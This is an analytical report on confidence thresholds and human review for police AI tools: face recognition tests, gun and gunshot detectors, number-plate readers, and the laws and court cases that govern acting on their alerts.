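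Demographic differences appear at thresholds outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though this difference could be chance because there were so few volunteers. At 7,727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 1.7% of Asian men.

In real use, poorer photographs and a larger database will narrow the gap. In the laboratory's figures, raising the threshold by 130 to 150 points roughly halved the FPIR, so offsetting a database 106 times as large would require raising it by about 1,000 points. By that rough estimate, the threshold that gives an FPIR of 1% would move from 2,343 to about 3,300, which is still inside the gap. Idemia's software should therefore work with the national database when the photographs are clear. The test has no figures for blurred stills from security cameras.

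In its separate *Summary* (2025) on Idemia, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's test and other sources, and to monitor the service in use.

### The tests behind 0.60 and 0.64

For live face recognition, Mansfield used video from five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Volunteers walked through the crowds past the police cameras. They were not on the police watchlist, so no officer stopped them. The laboratory later replayed the video against its own watchlist of about 178,000 photographs, which gave about 4,000 walks with the volunteers' pictures on the list and about 4,000 without.

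| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 178,000 on the watchlist | Expected FPIR with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

Mansfield's report recommends a threshold of "0.6 or above" where operationally possible, and 0.60 is also the software's default. Some accounts say the laboratory recommended 0.64, but the report gives that number only as the lowest tested setting with no false matches.

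On these figures, a force that uses a threshold of 0.64 instead of 0.60 misses six more of every 100 people on the watchlist who walk past. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives the force's threshold as at least 0.6 and typically 0.64.

Some misses have little to do with the threshold. At 0.60, the software recognised 91% of volunteers when the street was quieter and 85% when it was busy. On the most crowded day, it recognised 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm and 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers' faces.

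The report calls the system equitable at 0.60 and above. With the stricter checks on face quality, six volunteers had false matches at 0.60. Four were Black and two were Asian, but six people are too few to show whether the difference was more than chance. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had false matches and 22 of them were Black, a statistically significant difference given that Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. Raising the threshold makes false matches too rare for a test of this size to detect a difference between groups, so the result at 0.60 doesn't show that the remaining errors fall equally on everyone.

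### False alerts per face and per alert

The Metropolitan Police had fewer false alerts on the street than the test predicted. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) reports that the force scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts. The test's rate for a setting of 0.60 and a watchlist of 10,000 would have produced about 420. For 0.64, the test could show only that there would be fewer than about 120. The street record is therefore the better guide to how rare false alerts are, though it counts only the errors that officers recognised and leaves out people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

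BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly matched were Black. How strongly this suggests bias depends partly on the share of people scanned who were Black. If false alerts were random, the chance of eight or more out of ten being Black would be about 1 in 600 with a 30% share and about 1 in 18 with a 50% share. The watchlist's makeup also matters, because the software is more likely to confuse people of the same ethnic group and sex.

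Critics object to dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned, because the resulting rate is tiny even when most alerts are wrong. A person stopped by an officer cares more about the share of alerts that are wrong.

Mansfield puts the false alert rate in the Metropolitan Police's early trials, which ran from 2016 to 2019, at about one in 1,000 faces. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied some of the trials and found that only eight of 42 matches were correct, as Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* reported. The force rejected their conclusions, but both figures can be true of the same system, because false matches can outnumber correct ones when few wanted people walk past.

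The share of wrong alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner. This is the strongest part of the police reply because it uses the critics' own measure. The force adds that trained officers review every alert and that nobody was arrested because of a false one. Of the ten people wrongly matched in the year to September 2025, officers left four alone and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Those figures don't cover Shaun Thompson's stop in February 2024. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes.

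The low share of wrong alerts depends on where the force deploys its cameras as well as on the software. In that year London had about one false alert for every 300,000 faces and one true alert for every 1,450. If the same cameras watched a crowd with only one wanted person in every 300,000, about half the alerts would be wrong at the same threshold. The share of wrong alerts would therefore rise above 0.56% if a force moved its cameras to places with fewer wanted people.

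An alert may also draw objections when it identifies the person correctly. The year's 962 arrests amount to fewer than half of the 2,077 alerts that POST reported for 2024–25, and Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy campaign group, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Some were on the watchlist so that officers could check whether they were complying with court-imposed conditions. A higher threshold would not address this objection, which is about who is on the watchlist.

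### The Essex Police pause

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with software from a different company, Corsight. In its impact assessment, the force promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts equal between groups. Campaigners pointed out that this number came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It had no established meaning on Corsight's scale, on which the force had set its threshold at 55.

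Essex Police commissioned two studies of its own system. In one, by the University of Cambridge, 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford. The system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and it recognised men more often than women. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that false matches were very rare, but that four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, compared with one in four participants. If false matches were unrelated to race, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

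Essex Police's last live facial recognition deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, states in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force paused before the ICO's audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. One later account, based on a Corsight announcement, wrongly gives the audit as the reason for the pause. The Essex *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the Cambridge study had found a bias in the true positive rate.

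This bias differs from the one in the national database. Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught than White people on it, though nobody was wrongly matched as a result.

The other study was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which replayed the 2022 street video through Corsight's software:

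| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 180,000 on the watchlist | Expected false alerts with 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

At a threshold of 55, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89% in the laboratory's test and about 51% in Chelmsford. Part of the difference may come from the watchlist photographs, which the laboratory took on the same day as the walks. Both studies found that conditions at the site affected recognition, so a force needs to run a test on its own streets to find out how many people it misses.

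The laboratory found the same pattern as Cambridge, recognising 94% of Black men and 86% of White men at a threshold of 55, but the difference was not statistically significant. No single threshold fixes both this gap and the disparity in false alerts. Lowering the threshold to 45 narrows the gap from eight percentage points to five, but it produces more false alerts, mostly for Black women. Their false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 45 was 5.0%, while White women had no false alerts.

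The size of the watchlist can determine whether a threshold is acceptable. College of Policing guidance suggests a limit of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects a rate for Black women of about one in 375 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, which exceeds the limit, and one in 3,700 with 1,800 people, which is within it. At a threshold of 55 with 18,000 people, the expected rate is about one in 1,200. This is only just within the limit, and the estimate is based on false alerts for just one of the Black women in the test.

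Essex Police then asked the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, Paul Taylor, about other threshold settings. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting* (2026), he advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. If the threshold were lowered to 51, the system would find 1.7% more of the people on the watchlist, but he doubted that this was worth a 0.23-point rise in false alarms.

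Whether it is depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. The 0.23 points appear to refer to the watchlist of 180,000, so with 18,000 people on the list the rise would be about 0.023 points. Suppose 10,000 people walk past and ten are on the list. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would then add about 0.17 correct alerts and 2.3 false ones, or roughly 14 false alerts for each extra person found. If 100 were on the list, it would add 1.7 correct alerts and the same 2.3 false ones. A force looking for violent offenders might accept that.

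Essex Police kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. In 22 deployments the system scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, leading to 57 arrests, with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's false-match rates, that many scans would have produced about 62 false matches with a watchlist of 18,000, or six with 1,800. Essex crowds probably include fewer people from the groups with the most false matches in the test, and Corsight says it has since improved the software. The deployments can't show whether the bias that led to the pause has gone, because that bias was in which people on the watchlist the system misses, and a missed person triggers no alert.

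## Thresholds in weapon, gunshot and number-plate alerts

Weapon detectors, gunshot sensors and number-plate readers normally use an alert threshold, and a person should check each alert before police act. If a camera system misses a gun in a school, there may be no second chance, whereas police can often find a wanted person another day after face recognition misses them. Weapon detectors and gunshot sensors look for rare events that can kill within minutes, so their reviewers have seconds to decide. Reviewers of number-plate alerts have a little longer, since an officer can follow a car while checking.

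### The Kenwood alert

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches the images from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland introduced it in 2023 and connected more than 7,000 cameras. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, and the school district describe how an alert travels:

1. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun, and raises an alert if the estimate meets a set threshold.
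2. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either reject it or forward it to the district.
3. The district's safety staff look at it again and validate or cancel the alert.
4. If they validate it, they call the county police. If they cancel it, nobody should do anything more.

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, who was 16, was waiting for a lift home from Kenwood High School after football practice. He and three friends had been eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

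| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the district an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a county police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which students allege that eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four boys. The officers handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon. The lawsuit also alleges that the software had estimated a 90% probability of a gun.

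Omnilert's staff confirmed the image within seconds, but the district's reviewers quickly and correctly found no gun and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Police came anyway because the alert had also gone to people who had no part in the review. It went to five people in the school system and ten in the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal received it for awareness only. She opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture on her phone, which can push the cancellation notice out of view. She noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds. According to the district's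 timeline, the alert had by then become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no score and no mention that three people had already ruled out a gun.

Only a threshold above 90% would have prevented this, and it might also have suppressed alerts about real guns. Changing who gets the alerts avoids that risk. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, whose director told the Banner that "principals are not security experts". The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts and have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages. The district accepted this and retrained its administrators. According to the *Omnilert* page of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the students who sued have also asked the court to bar the software until the county has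 adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the district loses control of the notifications once police are involved. This weakness is harder to repair. A few weeks after the Kenwood stop, another Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

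The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. Allen's grandfather disputes the finding. The reasoning is weak, since a detector that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark hands or dark clothing. Settling the matter would require comparing false alerts across groups.

### How rare events swamp a good detector

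Suppose a detector checks one image a second from each of 1,000 cameras and wrongly flags one image in a million. It examines 86.4 million images a day and produces about 86 false alerts. If a real gun appears once every 30 days and the detector always catches it, there are about 2,600 false alerts for each true one.

In practice, images a second apart are not independent. A bag that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next ten, and a sensible system merges those detections into a single alert. This reduces the number of alerts, but false ones will still far outnumber true ones.

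*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* notes that testers often assess equipment such as mine detectors and cargo scanners by the share of real threats that set off an alarm and the share of harmless objects that do. The detector in the example would flag 100% of real threats and 0.0001% of harmless objects, but almost every alert would still be wrong.

Baltimore County's record is similar. According to Matthews, Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, 10,000 flagged objects would have led to 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four police calls. The lawsuit's conclusion that more than 99% of alerts were false goes a little too far, because some concerned replica guns or other objects worth checking.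 The totals combine alerts with all scores, so they don't show whether a score of 90% is calibrated. But if 90% is a common score, it can't be the chance that police will find a gun.

Even when reviewers reject nearly all false alerts, most of the alerts that reach police can still be false. If reviewers correctly reject 99% of the 2,592 false alerts in the 30-day example, about 26 get through. Police would then go out about 27 times and find a gun once.

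### How gunshot detection works

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so it reaches nearer microphones first. The software uses the differences in arrival time to calculate where the sound came from. It also classifies the sound as probable gunfire or as something else, such as a firework.

Employees of SoundThinking, the company that runs the system, then listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police. The company aims to finish this review within about a minute of the shot. In internal instructions that the Associated Press reported on in January 2023, the company told reviewers to consider whether the sound had the cadence of gunfire and whether its waveform looked like "a sideways Christmas tree". Reviewers can overrule the software in either direction. Unlike at Kenwood,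 they decide before any alert is sent, so officers never receive the sounds they reject.

A school safety officer who doubts an image in a weapon alert can watch a video or telephone someone at the scene. A reviewer of gunshot alerts has little to go on except the microphone recording. If the reviewer can't tell whether the sound was a firework or a pistol, only the police can look for evidence at the scene that could settle the question.

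### What city audits found

The New York City Comptroller's audit *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (June 2024) reports that only 13% of the police department's ShotSpotter alerts matched confirmed shootings. Among the months the auditors examined in 2022 and 2023, the highest monthly figure was 20%, according to Smart Cities Dive. Over six months, officers responded to 7,262 alerts that were not confirmed as shootings, or about 40 a day.

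Chicago's inspector general reported a similar figure in an earlier audit, published in August 2021. Police had found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 incidents, about 9% of their responses to ShotSpotter alerts over 17 months.

The results of both audits depend on what counts as confirmation. FOX 5 NY's *Most alerts from the NYPD's gunfire detection system are unconfirmed shootings* describes a reply in which the police department explained that a shooting is confirmed only if there is evidence such as shell casings, a gun, property damage, video, a witness or a victim. Real gunfire can leave none of these. A revolver keeps its casings, for example, and a shot fired from a car may leave them on the car's floor. The 87% of alerts without confirmation therefore include an unknown number of real shots.

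SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* gives a far higher figure, putting the system's audited accuracy above 97%. It argues that police would stop relying on the alerts if they kept leading nowhere, and adds that Chicago's police had not complained about false positives. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy, because an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the shooter has left or the noise was a firework, and so has no clear error to report.

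The audits count an alert as correct only if someone finds evidence, while the complaint-based figure includes every alert that nobody disputed. The true share of correct alerts is between 13% and 97%, a range too wide for setting a threshold. A police force could narrow it by comparing ShotSpotter alerts with emergency calls about gunfire in the same streets. If officers found evidence after 40% of the calls but only 13% of the alerts, missing casings would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

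The police department also rejects the comptroller's measure. It values the alerts because they get officers to possible victims sooner and give a more exact location than a caller can. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* reports that the department had not compared its response times with those for emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, the nearest equivalent. The department's defence is reasonable in principle, but it hadn't collected the figures to support it.

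Contract penalties give vendors a reason to set the alert threshold higher or lower. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, the city's contract had no penalty for false positives and gave SoundThinking a strong incentive to over-report. The company, however, says it guarantees 90% accuracy and pays significant penalties if it falls short. If a vendor loses money for a missed shooting but not for a false alert, its cheapest policy is to send almost everything to the police. A 90% guarantee corrects this incentive only if the contract counts an unconfirmed alert as a possible error.

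Cities have drawn different conclusions about gunshot detection. Chicago gave up ShotSpotter, and in November 2026 its council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract for gunshot detection despite little data showing that the technology works (Buchanan, 2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

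### Number-plate readers and the check by eye

A number-plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate to text and looks for that text on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. The confidence threshold applies to the reading. The comparison with the list has no score because the characters either match or don't. An alert may therefore not show the officer that one of the seven characters was doubtful.

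Few police forces publish their misread rates. More than a third of the alerts were misreads in a trial that police in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018. This can happen even if the plate reader is right about nearly every plate. Suppose it scans 10,000 cars a day and misreads 2% of them, and one misread in 200 matches a number on the list, which makes one false alert a day. If one car in 5,000 is on the list, the reader also produces about two true alerts a day, so a third of all alerts are wrong.

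US police policies commonly require an officer to check an alert by eye before making a stop. The officer compares the number in the alert with the photograph and the actual plate, looks at the issuing state and vehicle type, and asks a dispatcher whether the list entry is still current. In the example, a visual check that caught 95% of misreads would cut false alerts from one a day to one every 20 days, and about 2% of the remaining alerts would be wrong.

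San Francisco police skipped this step in March 2009. A plate reader mistook a 3 for a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus, and the resulting number belonged to a stolen truck. According to the court record in *Green v City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the photograph was too dark and blurry for the officer with the reader to confirm the plate. He radioed the number to colleagues, and the sergeant who stopped Green didn't compare the whole plate either. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her on her knees. As at Kenwood, a simple check would have cleared her, and nobody warned the person making the stop that it hadn't been done.

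A number-plate reader can read every character correctly and still cause a wrongful stop. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, police ordered a woman and four girls out of their car at gunpoint after a number-plate alert. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with the same number on a Montana plate. No confidence threshold for the reading would have prevented the alert, but a quick look at the car would have shown that it was not the stolen vehicle.

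### The case for a low threshold with quick review

The argument for a low threshold is that checking an alert takes little time, while missing a real one may be fatal. In the weapon example, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs about 22 hours to find one real gun. Most people would pay for three working days a month if it might prevent a shooting. The cost rule supports a low threshold as long as the reviewer rejects nearly all the false alerts. SoundThinking (2024) makes a further argument for gunfire alerts. It cites a 2018 New York police report in which 75–80% of shooting incidents went unreported to the emergency number, so discarding an alert would usually mean that no police came.

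A low threshold can defeat its own purpose, though, because alerts have to queue. Suppose one reviewer is always on duty, each review takes exactly 30 seconds, and alerts arrive at random. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

| Alerts a day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 3% | half a second |
| 864 | 30% | 6 seconds |
| 2,592 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

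Lowering the threshold enough to produce ten times as many alerts adds almost no delay, but producing 30 times as many delays the response to every real gun by more than two minutes. The waits would be longer on a night when alerts come in bursts, such as New Year's Eve for a gunshot system. An agency should set the threshold to suit its busiest hour, or bring in more reviewers for that hour.

A lower threshold also won't find a gun that the camera can't see. If a gun is hidden or too far away, its score may be close to zero, and a threshold low enough to catch it would flag almost everything. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville. An injured student's lawsuit alleges that Omnilert's software was running but failed to identify the handgun, and that the company didn't properly disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting,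 distance and weapon visibility. No court has yet decided these claims.

The main argument against a low threshold is that false alerts expose more people to police attention. Lungu and Johnson make this point in Route Fifty, while noting that some police agencies would rather act on imperfect signals than miss a serious risk. Officers who expect a gun arrive with their own drawn, so a false weapon alert is more dangerous than a false face match that ends in a few questions. According to the lawsuit, one of the officers thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Allen's grandfather told the Banner that Allen is in therapy.

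A low threshold does little harm if only reviewers see the extra alerts, so these two positions differ mainly on whether police should wait for the review. At Kenwood the review took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. A force could send a car at once and have reviewers check the alert while it is on the way, which would save those two minutes if the gun were real. But officers would then set out for every false alert that passed the first screening, and they would turn back only if the cancellation reached the car. A dispatcher could make this safer by telling officers from the start that the report comes from a camera and that nobody has confirmed it yet.

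## What the law requires

An agency needs legal permission to let AI decisions stand without human review, however accurate its confidence scores are. In the EU, the UK, the US and Canada, that permission depends mostly on how a decision affects someone and whether a person took part in making it. No binding rule in these places appears to let an agency skip human review just because a confidence score is high enough.

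### European Union

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 governs how police in the EU use personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. A parliament could therefore allow such decisions to skip routine human review above a confidence threshold, but a police force can't adopt that threshold on its own authority, however accurate its software is.

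Article 11 restricts acting on high scores without review more than it restricts dismissing low ones. In the earlier example of software that looks for stolen cars, ordering a stop without review harms the driver, so the article applies. Dismissing a match without review normally harms nobody whose data the software processed. But the article would apply if software dismissed a woman's report of violence without review, because that would significantly affect her.

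In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay. The court held that, under the EU's general data protection law, the calculation was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. If the same reasoning applies to the police, a decision is still automated when an officer approves every high score with a click.

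Police in the EU use software to compare airline booking records with databases and risk criteria. The 2016 directive on those records requires a person to review every match individually, so police cannot use a confidence threshold to decide which matches to review. The Court of Justice noted in 2022 that at least five of every six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches.

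The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include remote biometric identification, many police risk assessments and software that prioritises emergency calls. Detectors that look only for guns or gunshots don't clearly appear on the list. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the main rule for biometric identification, which is that the agency may not act on a match, even one with a high score, until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

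The EU AI Act's two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even where the check applies, it can be light. According to a recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may include the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks.

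Even without the two-person check, Article 5 of the Act bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of live biometric identification. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for searches made after an event. These rules are weaker than the two-person check, since one officer's review may satisfy both, but the Act also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to overrule the system.

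The Act is vaguer about accuracy. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the system's supplier must declare in its instructions. Article 9 comes closest to setting a threshold. It requires suppliers to test against "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. These thresholds apply to the system as a whole, and the supplier sets the numbers. A system that meets them can still produce a wrong match with a high score.

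Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), an amendment postponed the duties for police and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. For systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin, the deadline is August 2030. The Article 5 rule on live identification is among the prohibitions that took effect in February 2025.

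### United Kingdom

British law leaves more room for a review threshold. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated police decisions that have a legal or similarly significant adverse effect on someone and are made without "meaningful human involvement". A force may now make such decisions if it tells the person about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and provides human intervention on request.

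The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes biometric data that identifies someone. To make an automated decision using such data, a force needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. A high score alone is therefore not enough for an automated decision based on a face match, though it might be for one based on a number-plate reading.

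A force can also leave out the usual safeguards if, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This allows the review to happen after police have acted on the decision, which may be too late for someone who has already been detained. The government can also make regulations that define meaningful human involvement in particular cases, and these could in principle mention confidence scores.

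Other laws limit what software can decide. Police powers to arrest or search someone on suspicion belong to an officer, who needs reasonable grounds. A number-plate system could perhaps choose which drivers get a warning letter, but it couldn't arrest them.

Human review also doesn't excuse a force from testing its software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its face recognition was biased by race or sex. The force argued that officers checked every match. The court replied that the force had a duty to investigate bias itself, and that people also misidentify faces.

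On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new legal framework. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes setting out powers and obligations in statute, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds a code of practice that all forces must follow and independent tests for bias. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology.

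The announcement doesn't mention thresholds. The code could set them, or it could only require each force to justify its own. A single national threshold would work badly because each vendor uses its own scale. A limit on false alerts for each demographic group would be easier to apply across vendors, if it specified the watchlist size.

### Canada and US federal agencies

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirement for human involvement on a score for potential harm rather than the system's confidence. It binds federal departments and covers administrative decisions, so it doesn't govern arrests by city police. A department fills in a questionnaire about its system, and the answers produce a percentage score and one of four impact levels. Systems that score up to 50%, which fall in the two lower levels, may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must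 make the final decision if the score is higher.

A confidence score of 0.99 doesn't lower a Canadian case's impact level. A department can automate a minor decision whose outcome is uncertain, but a person must make a serious one even when the software is almost always right. This resembles treating errors above a certain level of harm as infinitely bad, except that the person decides even if the software is more accurate.

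In the US, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and provide suitable human oversight. The memorandum sets no minimum confidence score, allows waivers and doesn't bind state or local police, who make most US arrests.

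### Numbers in state law

The states regulate particular tools, and they differ in what they expect a person to do:

| State | What the law covers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Face recognition | A trained person who can change the decision reviews it; a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause |
| Colorado | Face recognition | Much the same as in Washington |
| Virginia | Face recognition | Police can't use a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application |
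| California | Police reports drafted with AI | The officer discloses the AI and signs to confirm having reviewed the report |
| Utah | Police reports drafted with AI | The officer discloses the AI and certifies having checked the report |
| Texas | Government use of AI to identify people from biometric data or online images | The person's consent, if gathering the data would infringe their rights |

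*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) surveys more of these statutes, including others that limit how much a match can count toward probable cause, the standard US police must meet for an arrest.

Washington requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, whatever score the software gives. Legally, whether a review is meaningful depends on the reviewer's training and authority, not on how long they look or how often they disagree with the software.

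Two of these states put numbers in their laws. Virginia approves a face recognition algorithm for police use only if it had a true positive rate of at least 98% in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body. An algorithm can meet this requirement and still produce many false matches. At the lowest threshold in the British test, Cognitec's software had a true positive rate above 98% but also returned a match in about a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database. Virginia also requires minimal differences between demographic groups but doesn't set a figure.

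Washington requires agencies to explain publicly how they will address error rates above 1%. That rate would be far too high for live face recognition, because it would mean about 30,000 false alerts among the 3 million faces that London police scanned in a year.

In its model policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells police to set a minimum accuracy standard but leaves the percentage blank for each agency to fill in. An agency could write 98% without saying whether that is the share of searches that find the right person or the share of matches that are correct.

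Disclosure rules can affect a case even without a numerical confidence threshold, because a judge who doesn't know an officer used AI has no reason to ask what the officer checked. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, describes an Arizona judge who learned that an officer had used AI to formulate the arrest report. The judge did not find probable cause and released the suspect.

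### Face matches in American courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest, and courts have begun to decide how much a face match contributes to it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he sued the detective.

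On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which cites Reuters, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide who is right. The judge's reported reasoning relied on the lack of corroboration and on the detective's failure to give "a full picture" in his warrant application of how he identified Osorio, and did not depend on the score.

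The detective's department allowed face matches only as investigative leads, according to the complaint. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers cities a policy with much the same rule, under which face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause.

A court in Ohio went further and suppressed evidence in a murder case. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* page reports that the defence likened a match by Clearview AI, a face search company, to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for a search warrant on its own. The judge agreed, and prosecutors appealed. The *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* from NACDL (an association of defence lawyers) and others argues that nobody can rely on a match as a positive identification.

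Comparing the software to an informant is useful because US courts already have a way to assess informants. They consider how reliable the informant has been and whether police confirmed details that an outsider wouldn't know. For software, the equivalents would be its error rate on similar images and some evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software matched her face and a robbery victim picked her photograph from a line-up. She spent ten hours in jail for a crime she did not commit. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that the judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her case because her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

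A line-up identification is much weaker evidence when a face search produced the suspect, because the software selects people who look like the offender. Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A court that treats the match and the line-up as independent evidence will overestimate their combined weight.

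### Whether a number can stand for probable cause

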